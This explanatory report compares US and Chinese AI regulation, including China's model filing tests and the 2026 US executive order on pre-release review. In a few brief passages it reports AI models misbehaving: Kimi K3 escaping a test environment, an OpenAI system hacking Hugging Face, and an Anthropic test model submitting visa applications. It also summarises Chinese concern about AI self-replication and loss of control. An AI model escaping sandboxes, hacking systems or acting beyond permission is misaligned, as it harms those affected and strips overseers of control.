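# Whether similar AI regulation in the United States and China makes safety cooperation easier or harder

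## What counts as similar rules, and what counts as safety cooperation?

The United States and China build the world's most capable AI systems, and both governments now regulate them. In 2021 and 2022, China became the first country to put detailed, binding rules on common uses of AI into force, according to Matt Sheehan's *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. Companies there must now report certain algorithms to the state, submit generative AI services for testing before launch, and label what those services produce. In the United States, President Trump revoked a Biden-era order within hours of taking office in January 2025, according to the news site Domino Theory. That order had required developers to disclose safety-test results to the government before release. Yet on 2 June 2026, Trump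 signed an order inviting developers to submit their most capable models for testing before public release.

The United States and China are rivals, but they now use some of the same instruments to regulate AI. People disagree about whether this makes it easier for the two countries to work together on AI safety, partly because they use "similar" and "cooperation" loosely. They call rules similar when the texts look alike, when the rules serve the same purpose, or when they are equally strict. "Cooperation" can mean anything from a seminar to a treaty with inspectors.

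### Who makes the rules

The central body in China is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, which has led the writing and enforcement of the country's binding AI rules. It is as much a party organ as a government one. According to Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, the CAC serves as the office of a Communist Party commission on cyberspace, whose chair, Cai Qi, is Xi Jinping's chief of staff. The CAC's director is also a deputy head of the party's Propaganda Department. The CAC both tests China's AI models and polices what people in China read online, and its policing role explains much about the tests.

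The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology co-signs the CAC's AI regulations and does much of the technical work behind them. TC260, a national cybersecurity standards committee under the CAC, writes the technical standards that companies follow to comply. In September 2025, TC260 and China's cybersecurity emergency centre published version 2.0 of an AI Safety Governance Framework, a catalogue of risks that includes the loss of human control over AI. The foreign ministry handles diplomacy, and the state planning agency coordinates AI policy between ministries, though the government has never publicly announced that role.

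American authority is more scattered. The White House acts through executive orders, which direct federal agencies. The Commerce Department runs export controls and houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models under voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI can make recommendations but cannot stop a release. Its position has weakened lately. By November 2026, it had no permanent leader, its staff were reporting to the White House and it had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

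The security agencies have gained influence. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the June order assigned the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Treasury to design a classified test of models' hacking ability. The test determines which models the order covers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also leads the AI talks with China.

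Congress has not yet passed a national law for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, so states have passed their own. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills with foreign rules, found that the most ambitious state proposals failed, while modest ones close to existing industry practice became law. The federal government wants a national law that would override these state laws. After the November 2026 midterm elections, WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) told clients to expect more congressional oversight.

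Neither country has one office that can both assess a frontier model and decide what happens to it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls this the "expertise-authority gap". In Washington, the testers at CAISI lack authority, while the security agencies have authority but little experience testing models outside their own specialities. In Beijing, several ministries have a claim to authority, and no agency specialises in frontier risk. China's nearest equivalent to CAISI, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of institutes and does no testing itself. Two countries can therefore have similar rules but no matching offices to discuss them. Sheehan thinks the CAC would be the best counterpart for talks on mandatory testing, but adds that it has little experience dealing with foreign officials on technical questions.

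### Tools, purposes and enforcement

*Causes and conditions of cross-national policy convergence* (Holzinger and Knill, 2005) defines policy convergence as the growing similarity of policies over time. Two countries whose rules have always been alike have not converged under this definition. Holzinger and Knill analyse only the policies governments adopt, not what those policies achieve, because adopting a programme "is a poor predictor of its implementation".

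Governments do copy one another's rules, but two governments under the same pressure can also arrive at similar rules separately. Similar AI rules alone are therefore not evidence that US and Chinese officials have been talking to each other.

Convergence of tools means that two governments come to use the same kind of regulatory instrument, whatever each uses it for. Convergence of purpose means that they come to regulate for the same reasons and against the same harms. The first can occur without the second, though it is easy to assume they go together. For example, Houlihan points out in *Sport policy convergence* that many countries have invested in elite sport in much the same way for quite different reasons. East Germany wanted diplomatic recognition, Canada a stronger national identity, and Australia parity with its former imperial power. Houlihan adds that convergence often shows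 most clearly in the choice of instruments. An observer who looks only at instruments will therefore tend to find a lot of convergence.

Convergence of enforcement, which is a separate matter, means that two governments come to apply their tools with similar force, to similar companies, and with similar consequences for those that refuse to comply.

Both governments now test AI models before release, but they began with different concerns. China's CAC built its tests around what it calls "content security", to keep AI from disrupting the state's existing controls on online content. The American test measures how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software.

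Enforcement differs too. China's requirement is mandatory, while the American order leaves developers free to decline. In that order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the White House begins by refusing to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". It is less clear how free developers are in practice. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described the arrangement as de facto licensing in October 2026, when the administration had still not published its testing framework.

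The purposes of the rules also change over time. In roughly the past two years, the CAC and the bodies under it have begun to address AI-enabled cyber attacks, psychological harm and the risks of AI agents, so Chinese and American concerns now overlap more than they did.

The two governments can regulate AI for the same purpose and still be deeply hostile to each other. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle* describes "parallel fears", with each government suspecting that the other will use advanced models to attack its networks. Both then regulate against the same harm, and each regards the other as a likely source of it.

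Shared vocabulary can hide the differences. Xi Jinping called in July 2026 for AI that is "secure and controllable", a phrase an American official could also use. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat who now works on AI safety, warns in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that such terms may refer to protecting users or to protecting a country's own technology from foreigners. A participant in unofficial talks observed in Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* that, for Chinese policymakers and companies, "AI safety" still mainly meant practical matters they were already dealing with, including American chip restrictions, model filing and content compliance.

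### A ladder of cooperation

Safety cooperation is anything two states do together to reduce AI accidents and misuse. Its forms can be roughly ranked by how much each government has to reveal and how much it depends on the other's conduct.

1. Exchanging information. Officials or experts describe the risks they have seen and how they test for them. This demands little trust. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, concedes that Americans could not take a Chinese official's word that Beijing treats a risk seriously, but argues that a conversation soon reveals whether the other side has thought hard about it. The danger is leakage, since knowing how to test for a dangerous ability can be close to knowing how to build it. Sheehan's rule of thumb is to share a technique that would make a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable.

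2. Parallel domestic measures. Each government tightens its own safeguards for its own reasons, with some knowledge of what the other is doing. Neither promises anything. Sheehan calls this "AI safety in parallel" and expects the decisions that matter most to happen inside the two countries. Without that mutual knowledge it would hardly count as cooperation at all, only as two governments minding their own business.

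3. Warning each other of incidents. The governments keep a line open for emergencies, such as an AI system attacking computers across a border. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, proposed an "AI red phone", and in September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up an incident channel. A line is useful only if somebody answers. During the spy balloon incident of 2023 the US defence secretary tried to reach his Chinese counterpart on a telephone link built for crises, and the Chinese military did not connect the call.

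4. Common tests. Both sides measure the same dangerous ability in the same way, so that a result in one country means something in the other. Beijing Review (2026), a Chinese state magazine, has suggested joint approaches to risk classification, safety assessment and red-teaming, which means attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses. A classified American benchmark is an obvious obstacle.

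5. A verified agreement. Both governments accept a limit, and each can check that the other is keeping to it without having to take its word. A bare promise falls short of this. In 2015 the United States and China agreed not to conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage. Kimmel calls that agreement short-lived and unenforceable, because it turned on intent and neither side trusted the other to judge intent.

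The steps on the ladder need not be taken in order, and people disagree about where to start. Under Plan A, a scenario that Kimmel discusses, the two countries would go almost straight to the top by declaring their computing power and pausing AI training by 2029. Kimmel doubts that China would accept the transparency this requires, and thinks Beijing may see such a deal as a covert way to contain it. Sheehan treats binding agreements as a bonus. Brookings' *How the US and China Can Cooperate to Reduce Urgent AI Risks* recommends postponing red lines and limits on release until regular technical exchange has restored a minimum of trust, and keeping that exchange separate from bargaining over export controls. Sheehan says more bluntly that the United States should walk away if Chinese officials only want to trade safety cooperation for chips.

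Similar rules may not matter equally at every level of cooperation. Two governments whose domestic laws have nothing in common can still run a hotline, but common tests make little sense unless both governments test models. Evidence that similar rules help or hurt at one level is therefore weak evidence about the others.

### Official and unofficial talks

Diplomats distinguish between Track I and Track II talks. Track I talks are official talks between governments, such as a meeting in Geneva in May 2024 and the dialogue that Washington and Beijing agreed to start after the Trump–Xi summit of May 2026. Track II talks are unofficial and involve experts who do not speak for their governments. Track II talks are more common. Kimmel cites Concordia AI, an organisation that connects Chinese and Western safety researchers, which counted 12 Track II dialogues on AI between China and the West.

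Only Track I can commit a state to anything, but the people in Track II are sometimes close to power. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, has signed statements on AI red lines alongside Western scientists and backed the creation of China's AI safety association.

Former officials and people involved in Track II seem to expect different things from an official dialogue. Kimmel asked seven former US officials and six people from Track II and AI safety work to rate twelve possible topics for one. Both groups thought cooperation valuable, but the former officials rated only two topics above 50 percent for feasibility: nuclear risk and the use of new models to fix flaws in open-source software. The Track II group was more hopeful about nearly everything. A survey of thirteen people, found mostly through Kimmel's own contacts, can't show which group is right. Still, the gap is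 a reason to treat a Track II statement as evidence of what experts would accept, and to look for separate evidence of what governments would accept.

### Two rival answers

One view is that shared tools give the two governments common ground. Officials who test models before release face the same practical problems and can compare methods without signing an agreement. Sheehan argues that the United States should not copy China's system, parts of which conflict with American values on free speech, but could learn from its regulatory mechanisms, much as Chinese policymakers already borrow from America. A September 2026 article from Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, reported encouraging signs that the two countries are beginning to agree on the importance of AI safety and security.

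The opposing view is that when both governments use similar tools, each sees the other tightening its hold on a strategic technology. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes how this happens on both sides. Chinese analysts see the Pentagon's pressure on Anthropic, and Anthropic engineers working inside the NSA, and conclude that Washington will not let a private lab's safety commitments stand in the way of national security. American analysts see Beijing steering its AI companies and often conclude that the state has already nationalised them in all but name. On this view, even a sincere safety rule can look like containment to the other government, and whenever one government takes more power over its AI labs, the other has a reason to do the same.

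## How do algorithm registration and model filing work in China?

China has two procedures that are easy to confuse because officials call both *bei'an*, or filing. A company reports to the algorithm registry after launching a service, but it must complete model filing before launch. Both could apply to a Beijing company that starts with a short-video app, adds a tool for making synthetic voices and faces, and then builds a chatbot.

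### Registering an algorithm

The video app chooses what each user sees next, so it falls under the rules on recommendation algorithms, which took effect in March 2022. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) traces these rules to a 2017 party backlash against ByteDance, whose news apps let algorithms decide what people read. The party thought this threatened its power to set the public agenda. While drafting the rules, officials added provisions on other complaints, such as delivery drivers' working conditions and unfair price discrimination.

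Companies have to register only algorithms with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", roughly those that can influence what large numbers of people think or do. This plainly covers a popular video app but presumably not software that schedules machines in a factory. Under Article 24 of the rules, a company has ten working days after launching the service to register, so registration doesn't delay the launch.

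The company must report how it trained and deployed the algorithm, including which datasets it used, and complete a security self-assessment. The CAC then publishes only a limited version of the filing.

The company must go back to the registry for its voice-and-face tool. Since January 2023, China has also regulated AI-generated or AI-altered content as "deep synthesis", a term the technology company Tencent promoted as a more neutral name for deepfakes. According to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), an overview from the law firm Han Kun, technical suppliers must register as well as the companies whose services people use. If our company rents its voice engine from another firm, both may need to register.

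The early rules had modest direct effects. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) credit them with pushing platforms to let users switch off recommendations, but judge many provisions, such as a duty to "actively transmit positive energy", too vague to enforce. They think the registry mattered more as preparation, because it gave CAC officials practice in dealing with AI companies and taught them which information was useful to request.

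### Filing a model

Chatbots face a harder procedure. In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published draft rules for generative AI that required all training data and output to be true and accurate, a standard no chatbot could meet. Scholars held roundtables and proposed changes, while Baidu and other large companies lobbied quietly. The CAC adopted many of the suggestions in the final measures, published in July 2023.

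Article 17 of those measures requires a security assessment. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) provided the details in February 2024, and SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes it as setting a clear standard for the assessment. The State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard with the same main thresholds, took effect on 1 November 2025. Some companies helped draft the standards they are assessed against. Baidu and the cloud businesses of Alibaba and Huawei worked on both texts, and DeepSeek worked on the national standard.

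Companies run the safety assessment themselves, though they may hire an outside assessor. Under the 2024 document, an in-house report must be signed by the company's legal representative, the person responsible for the assessment and the person responsible for its legal part. The company submits the report with its filing, and regulators review the results and decide whether the service can launch.

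A company that builds an app directly on someone else's filed model can register with its local internet regulator instead of completing a full national filing. It must still show users the model's name and its filing or registration number.

American companies also file. By November 2026, Apple had completed filing to extend Apple Intelligence to its tablets and laptops in China, according to a headline listed with Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

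### Passing or failing the tests

Our company builds its own model, so it starts with the training data. It must take a sample from each source, such as a website, before collecting anything. If more than 5 percent of the sampled material is "illegal and unhealthy", the company cannot collect from that source. It samples again after collecting, applies the same limit, and filters whatever remains.

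Next the company writes test questions. The main bank must have at least 2,000 questions designed to provoke bad answers, and the company must update it at least once a month. The company also needs two smaller banks of at least 500 questions each, one with questions the model should refuse and the other with questions it should answer.

An answer to a question in the main bank passes if it contains none of 31 listed risks. Sheehan (2026), in *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, describes the test as requiring "correct" answers to at least 90 percent of thousands of questions. An answer with an ordinary factual mistake can still pass, unless the mistake is harmful or the service works in a sensitive field such as medicine. The company must have people check answers to at least 1,000 questions from the bank and use software to check answers to at least 1,000.

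Suppose the company gets these results:

| Check | Smallest sample allowed | Threshold | Company's result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable | 3,880 of 4,000 (97%) | Pass |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of all data | At least 98% acceptable | 98.5% | Pass |
| Answers, checked by people | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable | 930 of 1,000 (93%) | Pass |
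| Answers, checked by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable | 915 of 1,000 (91.5%) | Pass |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% | 290 of 300 (96.7%) | Pass |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses no more than 5% | 21 of 300 (7%) | Fail |

The model fails because it refused 21 of the last 300 questions, and the limit is 15. The bank these questions come from must cover China's political system, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs". To pass, a company therefore has to train its model to discuss these subjects in an acceptable way rather than refuse every political question.

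Under the national standard, one missed threshold makes the whole section on model output non-compliant. Under the 2024 document, a company could instead report that it met the requirements in part, describe what it had tried and explain how it planned to fix the rest. It is uncertain how strictly regulators apply the national standard. It is formally a recommended standard, and a note to the English translation from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology questions whether officials can enforce its more demanding parts when Chinese companies release new models so quickly.

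After launch, the company must monitor what users type, suspend service to people who repeatedly enter forbidden material, and repeat its own assessment after important updates. It also needs a list of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords, which it should update every week.

### How many services have filed, and how long they wait

By 31 October 2026, companies had filed 1,245 generative AI services and registered another 955 applications that run on filed models, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). At the end of 2025, the totals were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Companies therefore filed 497 services in the first ten months of 2026, more than the 446 they filed in all of 2025.

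Waiting times seem to have fallen. Sheehan writes that some companies at first waited several months without knowing whether regulators would approve their models. By February 2026 the average in Beijing was two months, according to a city government press conference reported in GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Officials credited one-on-one guidance for applicants. The figure is the city's own and covers only Beijing, which nevertheless had the most filings of any place in the country, with 216 models.

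Two months is still a long time when companies release new models several times a year. It is also an average, so it is a poor guide to how long regulators would take to review a model that worried them.

### "Small, fast, flexible"

Chinese officials describe their approach to writing these rules as *xiao, kuai, ling*, or "small, fast, flexible". They issue narrow regulations on particular problems and reuse tools from earlier regulations, rather than passing one broad AI law as the European Union did. For example, the registry first covered recommendation algorithms, and the CAC later extended it to deepfakes and chatbots. Much of the detail goes into technical standards, which officials can revise without amending the regulation.

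Sheehan argues that this method let regulators learn about the technology as they regulated it. When CAC officials first met companies about their algorithms in 2022, they understood the technology only crudely. After years of writing test procedures and reviewing results with companies, they understand it much better, and he thinks enforcement has become quicker and more reasonable.

Sheehan uses this history to answer Americans who say that regulating AI would mean losing to China. China largely caught up with the United States during four years when it had the heaviest AI regulation in the world. He attributes most of that progress to research talent, capital and computing power, and doesn't claim that regulation caused it. He says American companies have since regained some of their lead because they have more money and chips.

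The timing shows that a country can regulate AI heavily and still advance quickly, but it can't show what progress the rules prevented. Some companies looked at the requirements and gave up on generative AI for industrial uses, and nobody knows what they would have built. Singer and Sheehan also describe the catch-up years as a period when Beijing relaxed its controls because it feared falling behind, and their main example is the softened 2023 measures. The Chinese record is therefore better evidence for regulation that officials adjust under pressure from industry than for heavy regulation in general.

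### Rules added in 2025 and 2026

Most of China's AI rules are regulations from ministries and agencies, which rank below laws. In October 2025 the national legislature added a clause on AI safety and development to the Cybersecurity Law, effective 1 January 2026, according to *人工智能月刊* (2025), a digest by the law firm Merits & Tree. The other main additions to China's AI rules cover labelling, companion chatbots and AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision.

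The CAC and four other departments issued the rules on AI companions on 10 April 2026. The rules ban virtual partners for minors and require a parent's consent for children under 14, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China. Providers must also carry out a security assessment at launch, after major technical changes, and when they reach one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, according to an analysis from the University of Cologne. These size thresholds are new compared with the question banks, which apply to services of any size.

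The companion rules may already have changed what companies offer. The state-run Global Times reported that ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen had announced they would shut down their personalised agents on 15 July 2026, the day the rules took effect (Ma and Zhang, 2026, *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents*). Doubao cited only a "product adjustment", and an analyst told the newspaper that weak commercial prospects may have played a part.

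The CAC and other bodies issued joint guidelines for AI agents in May 2026. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and that users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. A national standard that followed in June gives agents digital identities, which Cao's *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard* (2026) likens to identity cards.

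### What the tests leave out

The 31 risks in the national standard are mostly political, social and commercial. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", including subversion of state power, separatism, harm to the national image, terrorism and pornography. Nine are forms of discrimination. The rest include copyright infringement, leaks of personal information, and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine and finance. Each values or discrimination risk needs at least 50 test questions, and each of the others needs at least 20. A company that writes the minimum of 2,000 questions must include at least 850 on values and discrimination and 280 on the other risks, and can choose the topics of the remaining 870.

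Some of this overlaps with what Western developers test for, including terrorism, discrimination and privacy. But the Chinese tests examine the content of a model's output and do not measure its capabilities. Instructions for making a nerve agent would presumably count as content that endangers national security, but the standard doesn't require a company to measure how much its model could help someone make one. Similarly, companies must check their own systems for security holes and backdoors, but they don't have to measure how well a model can break into other people's computers.

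In a 2024 document, TC260 told companies to pay close attention to AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to the possible use of AI to write malware or create biological and chemical weapons. The document gave no test or threshold for these risks, and the requirements in the 2025 national standard include no equivalent instruction.

Chinese officials have since written more about extreme risks, mainly outside the filing system. In the September 2024 safety framework, they wrote that future AI might acquire resources, replicate itself and compete with humans for control, according to The Straits Times. In the 2025 version, they added that a sudden leap in intelligence might precede this. Wagner and Lindblad reported in *AI Safety in China* in September 2026 that the regulator had flagged both loss of control and AI's biological risks, and that TC260 had issued version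 3.0 of the framework.

Authorities also began building a safety benchmark for large models in July 2026. It addresses concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*). Those are practical problems for ordinary users and businesses, quite different from the hacking ability that worries American officials.

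There is already evidence that models need to be tested for dangerous abilities. In August 2026, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. A model could do this and still score perfectly on the Chinese question banks, because the questions test the content of its answers.

Another gap is that a company doesn't have to file a powerful model that it trains and uses only internally, such as for research or to write its own code. This is because both the 2024 document and the national standard define a generative AI service as one that provides content "to the public". General laws on data and cybersecurity still apply, but they don't require the filing tests. The company must file if it later opens the model to the public, but by then it may already have been using the model for months.

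Beijing may soon have to decide whether this system is enough to handle models with advanced hacking ability. In *China's Mythos Moment*, Zhang expected a Chinese lab to match the hacking ability of Mythos, the Anthropic model that alarmed the White House in 2026, but left open how the Chinese government would respond. Hogue-Spears, in *China’s “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built*, argues that Beijing would need to add little to its existing system. That seems right about legal power, since regulators can already hold back a public launch. They would still need a way to measure hacking ability, and a new rule if they wanted to examine a model that its developer kept in-house.

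## How does the United States now review advanced models before release?

In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers to report safety-test results for only the largest AI models. Trump ended that requirement in January 2025. Federal testing before release then became entirely voluntary, under developers' agreements with CAISI.

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first of these agreements in August 2024 with CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute. Government testers got access to major new models before and after release, but the companies still decided whether to launch them. In May 2026, Google and Microsoft were among the companies that agreed to give the government access, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*. Around the same time, CAISI's parent body announced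 that a task force from several agencies would test cutting-edge models before public release. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* called this a sharp reversal of the White House's hands-off policy.

The reversal followed Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April. The labs went along, and Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that they saw a partnership with the government as a way to avoid harsher measures.

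### The order of 2 June 2026

Trump nearly issued an order on model testing in May. He withdrew it over concerns that its 90-day review would hurt American labs competing with China, according to *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, a pair of Council on Foreign Relations commentaries by Ferren and Nguyen. The order he signed on 2 June kept most of the draft's structure. Its review system is in section 3.

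Section 3(a) of the White House order instructs the security agencies to build the classified hacking test and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and others. Officials may share results with developers "as appropriate", but the public cannot see the test or the threshold.

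The definition covers only hacking ability, so it would exclude a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at breaking into computers. Even for hacking, the threshold is hard to set. Nguyen points out that a model can look unremarkable in isolated testing and become a powerful hacking tool once someone builds it into an automated system with access to real networks. Officials will miss dangerous models if they set the threshold too high, and overload the few people able to do the testing if they set it too low.

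Under Section 3(b), a developer that chooses to take part can ask whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners.

The 30 days are counted back from the release to partners, which may be well before the public launch. If a developer plans to give a model to selected partners on 1 October and to everyone else on 1 November, the government's access could begin on 1 September. Under the May draft, it could have begun on 3 July. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico's description of the shorter period as the industry's latest victory against federal oversight. Some industry officials had pushed for only 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive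 Order* (2026), an analysis from a Washington lobbying firm.

The signed order also added the Commerce Secretary to the list of officials to consult. It doesn't mention CAISI, and a Commerce Department spokesperson declined to explain the omission to Axios' *AI+ Government*.

Early access is meant to give defenders a head start. Under section 2, the Treasury runs a clearinghouse in which government and industry look for software flaws and distribute fixes, ideally before attackers have an equally capable model. Ferren doubts that this will work well, because finding flaws is often easier than getting fixes installed. School districts and water plants are slow to install them, and the federal government has cut many of the cybersecurity staff who would coordinate the effort.

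Section 3(c) provides that nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore cannot use section 3 as the legal basis for a licensing system, but they keep the powers they have under other laws, such as export controls. A company could not sue to enforce this limit, because under section 5(c) the order creates no legal rights against the government.

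### What happened to Fable and GPT-5.6

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used those other powers to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Kahn 2026, in Fortune). The ban applied to foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, presumably because it had no quick way to check each user's nationality.

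Anthropic announced on 30 June that the department had relaxed the controls. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had spent two weeks working with the company to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). The word can mean anything from blocking hacking requests to supporting government policy, so it gives other developers little idea of how to avoid the same controls.

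OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6 while Fable was offline. On 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to do so. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the request "bad news" and wrote that OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone that day. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

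OpenAI gave the government its list of partners. It is unclear from the company's announcement whether officials could remove names. An earlier Center for American Progress article by Adam Conner, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, makes the stronger claim that the administration now decides who gets early access.

The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August, close to the order's 60-day deadline, but declined to publish it. In October, Conner was still asking which models it covered, who was allowed to read it, and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to allies such as Britain, whose AI Security Institute also tests frontier models. It matters for any common tests with China too, since a developer that can't share a model with Britain is unlikely to be allowed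 to share it with China.

### Open-weight models

This system works less well for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. A developer could let the NSA test one before publishing it, but once it is published, nobody can switch it off as Anthropic did with Fable. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still reduce the risks, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

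In July 2026 the administration considered going further by banning or limiting open-weight models, amid talk in Washington of fighting Chinese AI, according to Masnick (2026), a Techdirt writer who opposes the idea. Nvidia organised an open letter defending such models. OpenAI and Google signed it a few days late, while Anthropic did not sign and published its own position.

Because the framework is secret, outsiders can't tell whether it treats open-weight models differently. Even a strict American rule would address only part of the problem, because Chinese companies publish capable models without NSA review. Ferren notes that researchers have already reproduced Mythos-style reasoning about software flaws with open-weight systems.

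### Is this a licensing system?

Conner argues that these steps together amount to licensing, though no single one does. The government sets the standard a model must meet, influences who gets it early and tells the company when it may launch. Conner thinks OpenAI agreed to hold back GPT-5.6 because it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) make a similar point in *The strongest AI bills yet*, a briefing from the AI policy publication Transformer. They describe a Senate bill that would require approval before release as formalising what the administration already does.

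The administration's formal position, set out in section 3(c), is that it has created no licensing requirement. That is legally correct, because a developer that declined to show the government its next model would break no rule by launching it. Companies may also have their own reasons to take part. Ferren expected them to do so voluntarily, if only to forestall more invasive regulation later.

The events of June still make it hard to see the arrangement as ordinary voluntary cooperation. A company asked to delay a release now knows that the Commerce Department can take its product off the market within hours. It is uncertain whether the department would do that to punish a refusal, because no developer is known to have refused. The evidence comes from two companies in one summer, and Conner can only infer what OpenAI was thinking.

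An unofficial licence may in some ways be worse for companies than an official one, because a licensing law would normally set out what an applicant has to show and let it appeal. American developers have neither protection. Conner worries that an administration could play favourites, for example by treating the Republican National Committee, but not the Democratic National Committee, as a trusted partner before an election. Conner doesn't oppose all intervention, and concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Conner mainly wants Congress to write rules, with disclosure and review by the courts.

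### The September commitment

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a set of promises at the White House called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Microsoft isn't among the signatories. Trump published the commitment as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", using his preferred name for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

The signatories promised internal controls to monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended, with staff who have enough authority to stop models from breaking into other systems. They also promised outside evaluation and an independent board committee to review progress. Trump called the commitments "morally binding," but the White House announced no way to enforce them, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

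The meeting followed a run of security incidents, including one in which an OpenAI system hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The commitment relies on internal warnings, but Duball notes that on the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before that hack.

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, was more favourable, calling the commitment in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, though it left other questions unanswered. Companies that break their promises might face some legal consequences, since the Federal Trade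 Commission can sometimes act against those that mislead the public. However, Trump did not include the commission when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

The Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, oversees the commitment. It adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period to decide how the government should handle AI, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The period ends on 12 February 2027. At its first meeting, the task force commissioned a report on AI risks and discussed no new laws or rules.

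Its vice chair Emil Michael, a defence official, is to build a system for labs to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards). The first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The leaders told companies they would not tolerate late warnings, but Stan reports no penalty for them.

On 3 December the task force and the companies, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI, agreed on deadlines. By the end of the year, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies also "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline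 for external auditor*.

The pledges are still voluntary and carry no penalties. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline to finish. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract before the auditor has started work. The standards due in January are internal, so the companies may largely decide what the auditors check.

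### State laws

The binding American rules written specifically for frontier developers come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, protects whistleblowers and gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident.

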